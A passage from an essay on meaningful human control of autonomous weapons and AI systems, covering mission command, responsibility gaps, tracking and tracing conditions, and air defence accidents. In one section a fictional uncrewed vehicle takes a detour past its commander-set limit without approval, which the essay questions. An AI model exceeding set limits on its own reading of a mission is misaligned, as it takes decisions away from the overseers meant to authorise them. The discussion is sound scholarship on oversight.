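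In the West Point essay, Trabucco calls meaningful human control a "moving target" and does not claim that the three stages add up to it. The essay shows where people can exercise judgement, but not how much judgement is enough.

### From control to command

If commanders and designers make the most important decisions, "control" may be the wrong word for what people should keep. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose replacing it. They take meaningful human control to mean that an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. They argue that an army requiring such control would buy autonomous machines and then limit their autonomy, and would depend on a constant radio link that an enemy can jam.

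Their alternative, meaningful human command, comes from mission command, a doctrine with roots in the Prussian army that NATO now uses. A commander explains what a mission must achieve and why, and sets limits on the risks. Subordinates decide how to carry it out. Meaningful human command treats the machine as one of these subordinates.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional uncrewed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to a field hospital. It offers the commander three routes: a fast one in the open, a slower one partly under trees, and a very slow one with good cover. The commander picks the second and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report if its risk of detection rises above normal, and send a recommendation if changing route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time.

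When the vehicle raises more dust than expected, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 percent. That is within its limit, so it acts and informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only acceptable detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message that does not get through, but it takes the detour anyway because the purpose of the mission is to save the soldier without exposing anyone. The commander learns of this partway through and approves.

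Under the proposal, the commander has to state the purpose and limits clearly enough for a machine to act on them, but does not supervise the driving. Engineers and trainers have to certify beforehand that the vehicle will behave within known bounds. Accountability moves from the individual operator to the unit and its established chain of command. In an earlier version from 2023, by the researcher Kate Devitt, people write instructions in advance for particular situations, much as patients write directives about their future care. Hepworth and colleagues rely more on the machine to interpret a commander's purpose.

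Some of this is an existing position under a new name. According to Miller's *Command Responsibility* (2021), the United States had already argued at the UN talks that the issue is whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. Hepworth and colleagues reject a narrow definition of human control, but Roff and Moyes already wanted control to include measures before, during and after a conflict.

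On its detour, the vehicle went past a limit before anyone had agreed to it. This is less reassuring than Hepworth and colleagues intend when they present the detour as the initiative one would expect from a good soldier. It seems sensible with a stretcher on board. But if the vehicle carried a gun, and the limit were the edge of the area in which it was allowed to fire, few people would want it to infer that the commander's purpose justified going further. Commanders would have to say in advance which limits the vehicle may exceed. Hepworth and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet properly defined or measured a machine's understanding of an order. Until someone does, a commander can't be sure that the machine has understood the purpose of the mission.

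### Too many people to blame, or the wrong one

Hepworth and colleagues say that a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of an autonomous weapon, so a chain of responsibility always exists. The standard objection, known as the problem of many hands, is that when many people contribute to a result, it may be impossible to say that any one of them is answerable for it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) discusses this problem in European law on civilian AI. It describes responsibility, control and knowledge as fragmented, so that no participant has a complete view of the risks.

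Suppose the F-16's compound had become a clinic, but the analyst had used a month-old picture. The reviewer assumed the analyst had checked for a newer one, the lawyer judged the facts in the file, the commander followed the lawyer's advice, and the pilot flew to the coordinates. Each made at most a small mistake, and each can blame someone else. Unlike in Matthias's responsibility gap, a single person with the right facts could have foreseen this harm.

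An analysis from GIGA, a German research institute, argues that no single actor understands or controls an autonomous weapon well enough to be legally culpable when it acts unlawfully. It calls for binding prohibitions on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

All the blame can also fall on one person who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

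Most of the cases are civilian. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) mentions the operators at Chernobyl, the safety driver in Uber's self-driving car and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The airliner's autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification recognised, so only the pilots could be said to have failed. A nurse whose job is to catch a medical chatbot's mistakes could be blamed in the same way. In Trabucco's story, the blame would fall on the Reaper operator, who had 15 seconds to act.

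The two objections are compatible. If responsibility is hard to divide among a hundred people, it is tempting to assign it to the person who operated the system. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) offers some experimental support for this. It found that when a person and an AI share responsibility, people shift it towards the human. But the study compared a human with a machine, so it does not directly show how people divide responsibility between operators and designers.

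In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), participants oversaw an AI system that left them six, four, two or only one possible intervention. They did not hold the AI or its developer any more responsible when they had fewer options. If that holds outside the laboratory, an organisation could remove most of an operator's choices without people holding the designers any more responsible.

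### A name for each judgement

Defenders of shared control can reply that none of this is inevitable, because an organisation can write down, before it uses a system, which person answers for each judgement. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends a table that names who owns the design, data, testing, approval for use, daily operation and incident response.

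Armed forces are better placed than most organisations to divide responsibility among designers, commanders and operators, because their chain of command settles who bears final responsibility. Santoro points out that military justice also already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and he would apply the same distinctions to everyone involved. An engineer who followed sound procedures but made a mistake, a procurement officer who never asked for the test results, and an engineer who hid a known fault would each face different consequences.

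In the Reaper case, the designers would be responsible for building a drone that could fire without the operator's reply, and the planner for letting it strike so close to homes. The operator would bear only a little responsibility, for hesitating for 15 seconds. Good records would help keep the operator from being blamed for more than that. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on emergency response, suggests logging what an operator could see when approving a decision, as well as the decision itself.

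This is a good reply to the clinic example, where people made mistakes that an inquiry could find, but it works less well when nobody made a mistake. Suppose the drone's designers had tested the automatic strike over empty desert, where it was safe, and the planner had reasonably believed that operators always answer in time. Each judgement can be traced to someone and each was defensible, but together they led to six deaths. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the same difficulty in civilian supply chains, where several firms' technologies can interact to create a risk that stays hidden until someone uses the product. It recommends dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. That is a fair way to divide the consequences, but it doesn't mean that anyone foresaw the danger.

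An organisation could make one person responsible for how the parts fit together. In an army, that would naturally be the commander who authorises the weapon's use. But Trabucco warns that commanders rarely know fully how a system will perform. Unless they have the time and expert help to find out, and the authority to refuse to use it, making them responsible only decides in advance that they will be blamed for failures they had little control over.

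The reply also depends on a hierarchy that often doesn't exist. Palantir's engineers do not serve under the officers who use Maven. Someone who runs a coding agent has no authority over the company that trained the model. The outside tools the agent calls may come from firms that, as *Regulating AI Agents* notes, fall outside the main categories of the EU's AI Act. When one agent hands work to others, even the division of roles becomes unclear. According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), the coordinating agent has nominal authority but little access to the others' reasoning, while the others do the work without access to the wider context. A table of names can list everyone who took part even when none of them understood what the system would do, a situation the tracing condition is meant to rule out.

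## What makes control shared by many people count as human control?

The tracing condition is one of two conditions in a theory that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They wanted to explain how people can control a machine's action even if none of them is acting when it happens. They started with autonomous weapons but meant the theory to also cover cars and other civilian systems.

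### Control as responsiveness to reasons

The theory draws on an old debate over whether people can control their own actions if genes, brain chemistry and upbringing cause everything they do. Compatibilists think they can, as long as the causes are of the right kind. This suits the Delft project, because a compatibilist can think that people remain responsible for a decision they hand to a machine.

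John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in an influential 1998 compatibilist account that people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. One of its two parts is that the process producing the action must respond to reasons, which means it must recognise strong reasons in a wide range of situations and be able to act on them. Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help, know that helping is safe and right, and still be unable to go outside. Their own mind keeps them indoors, but it does not respond to a reason they recognise.

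The decision-making process must also be the person's own. People take ownership of how they decide when they believe, with good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those effects. A manager who settles an important question by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision. Someone who has been brainwashed, by contrast, may respond well to reasons, but the reasons are another person's.

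Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that the decision-making process need not take place entirely within one person's mind. A commander who launches a drone acts through sensors, software, staff and procedures, all of which can count as part of how the commander decides. In their theory, responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition and ownership becomes the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat both conditions as necessary for meaningful human control, but do not claim that the two together are sufficient.

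### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if it "demonstrably and verifiably" responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, no matter how many layers of software, equipment and organisation separate the people who hold those reasons from the outcome.

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which people know something only if their belief would have been different had the facts been different. Suppose a commander relies on a system to find out whether there are children at a target. The system tracks that fact if two statements are true:

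- If there were children at the target, the system would report them.
- If there were no children at the target, the system would not report any.

The system must track the commander's reasons as well as the facts. If the supposed children turned out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander might have reason to change the plan, and the system's behaviour would have to change with it.

Good results do not prove that a system tracks the right thing. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies without error, but it did so by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Testing it on more pictures of the same kind would not have revealed this, so a tester would have needed pictures of huskies in snow and wolves on grass. No system responds correctly in every imaginable case, and Santoni de Sio and van den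 Hoven accept that people must set a reasonable threshold for each purpose.

Control in this sense is an ongoing relation between people and a system. It depends on what the system would do across many possible cases, so even a parked car may or may not be under control. A weapon that hits a lawful target by luck was therefore not under control. People may still control a missile defence system that fires correctly while nobody is watching. They can also lose control without anyone changing the system, for example if a city introduces road markings that its automated cars can't read.

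People can secure tracking by limiting the situations in which a system operates. If automated cars cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists, planners can give the cars their own lanes. Similarly, people can restrict a gun that shoots down shells to closed airspace.

The tracking condition requires the reasons to be human but does not specify whose they must be. A car that will not exceed the speed limit, even when its driver wants it to, still responds to the reasons of the legislators who set the limit. The reasons also need not be good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who uses a weapon to gain an advantage, knowing that it cannot comply with the law of war. They think this attack meets both conditions and that the commander is clearly culpable for it. Their theory counts this as meaningful control because it is about who answers for an act, not whether the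 act was right.

### Tracing

Drunk drivers may be unable to control their cars when they crash, but we still blame them because they chose to drink when they knew they would drive. Philosophers call this tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it from one person's earlier choice to the many people behind a machine. At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must meet two requirements:

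- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

Aircraft have collision avoidance systems that swerve automatically, and pilots normally defer to them in an emergency. A pilot may override the system, for instance if the other aircraft's pilot has obviously overridden theirs. If a pilot tries to do this and the cockpit does not allow it, Van den Hoven holds that the pilot should have checked beforehand whether the equipment would let them do what they ought to do. But no pilot can inspect everything, so designers have a matching duty to make such checks possible. If designers neglected this duty, responsibility traces back to them.

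At least one person must both understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the soldiers will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have too little training or experience with it. There is still a responsibility gap, even though the programmers have the necessary knowledge and the commanders have accepted responsibility.

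Many people can therefore share the work of control, but at least one of them has to both understand the system and be responsible for it. With the drone that fired when its operator did not answer, probably nobody was in a position to understand what it might do near homes. If so, it was outside meaningful human control before it took off.

The same requirement limits Mark Roorda's argument that NATO's targeting procedure can keep autonomous weapons under control even if no operator takes part in the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not have to be close to the attack in time or space, but they do not accept that commanders understand a weapon just because a procedure tells them to assess it.

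### When a driver's reasons conflict with society's

When a car responds to many people's reasons, those reasons will sometimes conflict. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) ranks reasons by how closely they bear on what the car does. A driver may steer right to leave the motorway, leave the motorway to get home, and want to get home to sleep well and do a good job the next day. The intention to steer right is the most proximal of these reasons and the wish to do a good job is the most distal, though society's norms and values are more distal still.

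Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, reports a simple rule that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose for an automated car:

1. The car should respond to a proximal reason if and only if that reason does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that pass this test, the car should respond to the most proximal.

In their example, Lucy is on her way home and wants to steer the car herself. Her wish doesn't conflict with any more distal reason, so the car hands over control. A few minutes later, its sensors detect an obstruction, and Lucy isn't slowing down. Her wish now conflicts with safety, which is more distal, so it fails the test. The car takes back control and avoids a collision. On this theory, the car remains under human control when it overrules Lucy because it is still responding to human reasons, including her own wish to get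 home alive.

In a harder version of the case, the obstruction is a child, it is too late to brake, and the only way round is across a solid white line. If the designers have made the protection of life more distal than the traffic rule, the rule fails the test and the car crosses the line; with the order reversed, it stays in its lane. The designers have to settle this order in advance, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track.

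A car that followed the rule literally would also refuse harmless requests. If Lucy decided to take the longer road along the coast, the car would refuse because this conflicts with her more distal plan to go to bed early. But people are entitled to change their plans, and a more distal reason is not always more important. The ordering helps us work out who wants what from a car, but the rule would need many exceptions.

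Lucy's car also shows that control can mean two things. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) connects meaningful human control with two ideals. One is that individuals keep control and responsibility within complex systems, and the other is that society keeps control over how technology develops. A car that enforces the speed limit against its driver's wishes gives society more control and the driver less.

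Kozlovski adds that even a complete list of reasons may not settle a choice. Hospital software might recommend giving an organ to one patient because of their age, when other factors favour a second patient just as reasonably. There may be no common unit for weighing these factors, so any precise score would be artificial. A doctor who follows the recommendation could explain why the first patient was a good choice, but not why they were chosen over the second. Designers could have the software detect such cases and pass them to a person. But if these cases are as common as Kozlovski thinks, the software would leave many difficult decisions to the doctor.

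### What the theory asks of designers

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) translate tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can work towards. One of their two civilian examples is a hiring program. Applicants record video answers, and the program uses their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice to score them on traits such as creativity. It learned to do this from videos of current employees and their annual evaluations. The employer sets a pass mark, and the program lists the applicants who reach it. Neither the employer nor the applicants receive an explanation of the scores.

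The first property is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Car engineers already specify the roads, weather and traffic in which automation should work, and the human driver is responsible outside those conditions. The moral version adds what the system ought to do. A hammer can injure someone, but that is not an acceptable use of it. For the hiring program, designers would have to identify everyone with a stake in the result and write down limits, such as not marking people down for facial paralysis.

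The second property is that the people and the AI have appropriate and compatible representations, meaning working pictures of the task and of each other. If the recruiter thinks the program measures creativity, but it measures resemblance to employees whom past managers liked, their representations are incompatible. The designers would have to correct the program, or at least the recruiter's idea of it.

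Third, a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. A recruiter who sees only the names of successful applicants cannot notice an unfair rejection. The designers could show the recruiter the rejected applications and let the recruiter reopen cases. Otherwise, the responsibility should go to someone who can change the pass mark or withdraw the program.

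The fourth property is an explicit link between what the AI does and the actions of people who know they are morally responsible. People should be able to trace each rejection to a particular decision, such as setting the pass mark, made by someone who knew it would exclude people.

In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) tries to bring such proposals together for any kind of autonomous system. Calvert thinks existing frameworks for weapons and cars are too specific to apply elsewhere, and notes that one weapons framework includes no human except the operator. The new framework divides a system into components and relates each to people, organisations and processes at different distances from the machine. It builds on earlier work in which Calvert and colleagues added the automated car and its surroundings to the ordering of reasons,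 and proposed a score for how much control each person can exert.

The approach also allows control to change over time. Designers, regulators and society can deliberately update an automated driving system from a distance, while the driver and the car can both improve during driving. Calvert considers the driver's experience and training key to improving control, and also assumes that a car that learns will get better at following human reasons. It may, but changes in the car's behaviour can also make some of the driver's experience out of date.

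*Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (Umbrello, 2021) connects this work on design with Ekelhof's account of military targeting. At the operational level, the armed forces limit a weapon through briefings, target checks, legal advice and rules of engagement. At the design level, engineers make the weapon responsive to the relevant people's reasons and make its behaviour traceable to someone. Umbrello uses systems theory, which studies how a change in one part of a system affects the others, to argue that neither level is enough on its own. On this view, even a weapon that selects its own targets is not "fully" autonomous in the worrying sense, because people have restricted it at both levels.

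Suppose engineers have built a weapon to recognise warships on the open sea, and planners send it into a strait full of ferries. Even if the design is good and the planners followed every step, the weapon is now operating in conditions it was not built for. The two levels work together only if the engineers' knowledge reaches the planners in time and in a form they can use. Umbrello's approach shows why both groups matter, but tracing is still needed to ensure that someone understands how the weapon will behave in the strait.

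### Which reasons count, and is tracking enough?

Herman Veluwenkamp, a philosopher at the University of Groningen who helped propose the four properties, thinks the theory is unclear about which kind of reason a system should track. A motivating reason is the consideration a person acts on, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Lucy turns left because she wrongly believes the hospital is on the left, she has a motivating reason to turn but no normative one.

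Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe reasons as intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons, but Veluwenkamp argues that the theory needs normative ones. Even a person with an irresistible addiction acts on a motivating reason, the desire for the drug. Such a person lacks the ability to respond to the good reasons for stopping, and Fischer and Ravizza's account depends on that ability. The objection also casts doubt on the case of the unlawful commander, where the weapon seems to track only what the commander wants.

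Kozlovski replies with the example of a gambling addict who tells an automated car to drive to a casino, where the passenger will gamble away a child's college fund. There is good reason not to go, but it is far from clear that the car should refuse. Designers could avoid the problem by using the moral operational design domain to stop the car from evaluating passengers' destinations, while still preventing it from driving over their neighbours' flower beds. Veluwenkamp could also answer that people's right to run their own lives is itself a normative reason that the car should respect. This reply is plausible, but designers would still have to decide where that right ends.

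Veluwenkamp's other, more damaging objection concerns how some supporters of the theory use tracking to work out who is responsible. They hold that whoever's reasons the system follows is in control of it. But on many moral theories, at least some reasons are the same for everyone. For a classical utilitarian, if swerving would prevent the most suffering, the driver, the designer and the regulator all have the same reason to want the car to swerve. The car's response to this reason therefore does not show which of them controls it.

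Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses. Supporters could deny that reasons are ever shared in this way, which would rule out many versions of consequentialism. They could have systems track motivating reasons, which do belong to particular people, but then they could no longer rely on Fischer and Ravizza. Or they could use tracing instead of tracking to assign responsibility. Veluwenkamp prefers the third, which seems to require giving up the least of the theory.

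A simpler example also suggests that tracking is not enough for control. According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, control rests mainly on how well a system's behaviour aligns with its controllers' reasons, rather than on a causal link between them. But a car that reliably brakes for pedestrians responds well to their reasons for wanting it to stop, yet they do not control it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that they never treated tracking as sufficient.

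Some difficulties remain after tracing is added. A car could follow the traffic laws as legislators intended, even though the only engineer who understands it and accepts responsibility for it has retired and can no longer change anything. The car tracks the legislators' reasons, and its behaviour is traceable to the engineer's understanding. But if a new fault appears, nobody who understands it has the power to fix it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would probably reject this case, since they say that tracing should ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm, but their formal definition mentions only understanding. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require that responsibility match ability and authority, which is a useful addition.

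Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and argue that responsibility gaps do not exist. Such a gap would exist only if blame were fitting but nobody could be blamed. If blame is fitting, they say, there is a reason to assign it, and there can't be a reason to do something impossible. In an accident that seems to leave a gap, either nobody deserves blame or an engineer, manufacturer or regulator deserves it indirectly.

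Some think the real problem is a "control gap", where the causal control a machine or organisation has falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Such a gap exposes others to unacceptable risk, so the people who make and regulate machines have a duty to close it. Meaningful human control and safety engineering are two ways to do so.

This usefully directs attention to what people should do before an accident, but it is a less convincing reason to give up the older idea. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* opposes the view that the responsibility gap is a false problem, and treats blame as only one of several kinds of responsibility that can be missing. For example, a patient's family may want an explanation that no one can give, or no one may realise that preventing an error was their job. The argument from fitting blame addresses neither problem. Veluwenkamp's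 *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) has since proposed revising the concept by dividing it into epistemic responsibility gaps, which concern knowledge of who is responsible, and control misalignments.

### How well someone must understand the system

If human control depends mostly on tracing, it matters what counts as understanding a system. Kozlovski points out that the theory deliberately leaves open whether a person must know how a system typically behaves or must have expert knowledge of how it works inside. Abbink and colleagues note that even designers cannot fully understand many AI systems, so expert knowledge is often unavailable. A person will therefore usually have to rely on knowing how the system behaves, which people learn from tests, training and use.

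Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, lists what a general should consider before using an autonomous weapon. This includes the weapon's range and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in the particular battlespace, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, whether the staff could switch it off immediately, and how well its operators are trained. The general can find the range in a manual, but the staff would learn better by trying whether they could switch the weapon off in time. They may know more about this than a designer who has never seen the unit at work.

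Being "in a position to understand" is also a weaker requirement than understanding. A commander who has the manual but hasn't read it may be in that position, which could be enough to justify blame after an accident but wouldn't help prevent one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that commanders without enough training and experience may not feel that a system's actions are their own, even when the law clearly makes them responsible. Practice with the system could therefore help with both parts of tracing, understanding the system and feeling responsible for what it does.

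But experience has the same limitation as the wolf and husky pictures. Tracking depends on what a system would do in many possible cases, while operators learn only from the cases they have met. A driver who has supervised an automated car on a thousand journeys over dry, quiet roads may know very little about how it behaves in snow.

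## Does control arise in repeated interaction between people and machines?

A third view is that working with a machine changes how people see, judge and decide, and that the first two approaches leave this out. The tracking condition takes people's reasons as given, and dividing control among designers, commanders and operators is about which decisions each of them should make, with the people themselves also taken as given.

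An analyst might work with a screen that shows vehicles as dots, coloured by how suspicious a program rates them. After a year, the analyst may have learned what a suspicious vehicle looks like mostly from the red dots, and may describe vehicles to colleagues in the program's categories. Nobody ordered or designed this. The analyst still makes every decision, and nearly always agrees with the program. This agreement could mean that the program responds well to the analyst's reasons, or that the analyst has adopted the program's way of sorting vehicles.

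Pfaff (2026) describes the change in similar terms in *Fighting with Data*, published by the US Army War College Press. In older command systems, staff collected, compared and interpreted information themselves. Pfaff argues that AI-enabled systems redistribute this thinking across a network of people and machines, as well as speeding up existing procedures.

### From control to agency

Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, sets out this view most fully in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*. Bode argues that when people work with AI, agency, meaning the capacity to decide and act, arises from the interaction between person and machine and belongs to neither alone. Examining a headquarters' officers and its software separately would therefore not show how the two decide together.

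Bode prefers "agency" to "control" for two reasons. In the weapons debate, "control" at first meant control over the final step, the use of force, although later accounts extended it to a system's whole life. The word also suggests that influence runs only from the person to the machine. But an army that uses software to sort intelligence hands over some of the noticing, comparing and judging, and the results affect what people notice and judge afterwards.

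American and British military thinking mostly assumes the one-way picture. A British concept note from 2018 divides tasks according to what humans and machines each do best. Engineers have divided tasks this way since at least the 1970s, using what they call MABA-MABA lists, for "men are better at, machines are better at". In 2002 the safety researchers Dekker and Woods criticised these lists for presenting each side's strengths and weaknesses as fixed. If a machine takes over watching a radar screen, the person who used to watch it now waits for an alarm. That is a different job with its own weaknesses, such as difficulty staying alert.

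Bode's other main source is actor-network theory, an approach from the sociology of science and technology. In this theory, an "actant" is "whoever or whatever takes part in the process". A speed bump is an actant because it changes how people drive. Bode draws on related work that places agency in the relations between actants and in what they do together, rather than inside any one of them. Bode also doubts that purely machine agency exists, since people choose what a program is for and label much of the data it learns from.

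Bode places practices on a range from mostly human to mostly machine agency. Suppose three headquarters use the same program to propose targets. At the first, analysts write their own assessment before they open the program's, so most of the judgement stays with them. At the second, they investigate the program's top ten. At the third, they only check that each entry is complete before forwarding the list. All three have a person in the loop and could have the same written rules.

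A headquarters can also move along the range without changing its rules. A month of heavy fighting might lead analysts who used to write their own assessments to start from the top ten instead. Bode expects large volumes of data, time pressure and automation bias to push practices towards the machine end, and therefore wants militaries to map those practices and track them over time. The effects can also spread, because a label that one analyst accepts may become the input to another program that a different officer consults.

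The range has no units, and Bode sets no point at which the machine's share becomes too large. Political and military leaders would have to set that point for each use, and Bode suggests that a large share matters less when the machine processes data than when it nominates targets. The idea is still in development, and Bode leads a research project on it until July 2028. The project's description, the Center for War Studies' *HuMach. Human-Machine Interaction*, starts from the premise that existing scholarship does not yet capture distributed agency.

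### What happened in air defence

Air defence offers a longer record than newer kinds of military AI, because armed forces have been automating it for decades. For *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and the political scientist Tom Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least sixty states have operated. They chose systems that defend ships and bases at short range, protect wider areas or intercept ballistic missiles, and wanted to cover the leading developers of autonomous weapons and the period since the 1970s. They deliberately included two systems that campaigners had considered unproblematic, Phalanx and Iron Dome, and three types that had shot down airliners.

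For each system, Bode and Watts recorded how upgrades had changed the automated functions. Where they could, they also recorded the time from detecting a target to firing at it and the number of targets the system can handle at once, as rough indicators of how much room the operator has to act. Several of the short-range systems reportedly need only about six seconds to go from detection to firing.

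Bode and Watts then reconstructed five failures with unusually detailed public records about the operators. Three involved airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020. The other two were the 2003 Patriot shootdowns of a British Tornado and an American F-18, which Sharkey cites.

The Patriot sorts the objects its radar detects into types, such as aircraft or ballistic missiles, and shows them to the crew as symbols. It classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew sent the signal that prompts an aircraft to identify itself as friendly and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The software's criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have, and the army knew from earlier exercises that the friend-or-foe equipment performed badly. The crew had been trained to react quickly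 and trust the system.

After the Gulf War of 1991, official figures credited the Patriot with destroying 79 percent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 percent of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report put its success below 9 percent. The army nevertheless grew so confident in the automatic mode that it reduced crews' training and experience over the next twelve years. The officer who made the decision about the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training. Two of the Patriot's eleven engagements in 2003 were against friendly aircraft.

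The 1988 airliner case shows how a correct display can still mislead a crew. On 3 July, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The year before, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate *Stark* after its captain decided not to fire, killing 37 sailors, and the navy had since given captains more freedom to shoot. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter.

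The ship's Aegis combat system first gave the airliner track number 4474, then automatically changed it to 4131, and 4474 passed to an American navy plane landing on a carrier. The captain did not know about the change. The crew reported that the approaching aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, although Aegis showed it climbing. Anyone who looked up the old number would presumably have found the plane that was landing. Four minutes after the airliner appeared on the radar, the captain decided to fire.

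A nearby frigate, the *Sides*, received the same radar data through a link but had no Aegis system. Its captain held fire because the aircraft "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft". Comparing the ships doesn't isolate the effect of Aegis, because the *Vincennes* was also in the middle of a gunfight.

The Pentagon concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that combat stress had probably contributed significantly to the crew's mistakes. Bode and Watts reply that blaming human error hides how the machine shaped the task. The changed track number supports their argument because it shows one way a working display and a competent but frightened crew could together produce an error.

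The Patriot case fits the idea of distributed control almost as well. Engineers chose the classification criteria and senior officers cut the training, and Ekelhof could easily place those decisions in a chain. Bode's view adds the connection between them. The machine's reputation changed how the army prepared its crews, and less prepared crews then had more reason to rely on the machine.

### A standard nobody announced

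Bode and Watts see this record as evidence that decades of use created a social norm, not just as a series of accidents. A social norm is a shared and often unwritten understanding of what is appropriate. From the 1960s, armed forces worried that crews could not react quickly enough to low-flying anti-ship missiles, so designers automated detection and tracking, and on some systems also firing. Operators became supervisors, and each upgrade started from the role that the previous one had left them. In this way, six seconds could become accepted as enough time for human judgement without anyone having to decide that it was.

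Such a standard can fill a gap in a written one. For example, a US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before ballistic missile defences use lethal force since 1987, but it has never defined the term. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who spent many years working on the Patriot for the US Army, says that having a "warm body" at the control station meets the requirement in practice.

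*Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) extends the argument to loitering munitions and to software that supports targeting decisions. One example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition that its maker, STM, advertised as having "both autonomous and manual modes". In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used it to attack militias autonomously. STM then said that the operator fully performs the Kargu-2's missions.

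The example partly supports Bode's argument, since STM evidently thought that autonomy would attract buyers. But once the panel described an attack without a human decision, the company denied that its product worked that way. If a norm allows a small human role, it apparently did not yet allow attacks with no human role at all.

In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a committed opponent of autonomous weapons, wrote that Iron Dome and Phalanx "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control" because they operate in fairly controlled surroundings, shoot at munitions rather than people, and let a person override them. Its acceptance of a system that gives operators only a few seconds to veto an attack is better evidence that this standard has spread well beyond the armies that use it. But the campaigners may simply have been right. Amoroso and Tamburrini would also allow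 such systems, and they reached that view by argument rather than habit.

Repeated use does not prove approval, either. After the *Vincennes* disaster, the US Navy spent seven years on research and changed the Aegis displays. After the Patriot incidents, crews needed specific authorisation from the air force before firing. Bode and Watts regard these as adjustments that did not change the general trend. They may be right, but people who had fully accepted the small human role would have had less reason to make these changes.

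The study also relies on public sources, including manufacturers' advertising, and rules of engagement are mostly secret. Bode and Watts examined only failures in detail, so they cannot say how often crews catch a machine's mistake. Their catalogue is good evidence that the operator's role has shrunk. Showing that officials now consider the smaller role appropriate would require documents in which they defend a new system by pointing to what an older one already allowed.

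### Learning in both directions

The idea behind co-learning is that if repeated interaction changes people anyway, designers could try to make it change them for the better, and change the machine too. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) recommends co-learning for military teams, in special training centres called co-learning labs.

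Their main example is a rescue mission. A team finds someone who may be a missing soldier, but the person is injured and hard to recognise, and the scene could be an ambush. An AI system helps identify the person and judge the danger, and the team's leader has seconds to decide. The leader and the system have practised such missions together in a lab, where cameras, radios and trackers recorded what everyone did. Engineers used the recordings to retrain the system, so it now prioritises the information this leader tends to need. The leader has learned when its advice is reliable and which signs suggest it has missed something.

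Co-learning differs from getting used to a system in two ways. First, both the person and the system adapt, whereas ordinarily only the person does. Someone who has used a coding agent for months knows how to word requests for it, but the underlying model stays the same until its maker changes it. Second, a lab can deliberately include poor data, unfamiliar conditions and failures that might never come up in ordinary use. Stadelmann and colleagues describe calibrated trust as a state in which reliance matches a system's reliability, and co-learning as a process that produces and maintains that state.

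Machines mostly do not yet learn from repeated interaction with people. Stadelmann and colleagues say they know of no widely used generative AI system that keeps learning after its release. A machine that kept changing in the field would bring back Matthias's responsibility gap. Retraining the machine between exercises is probably safer, because engineers can test each version before the team relies on it.

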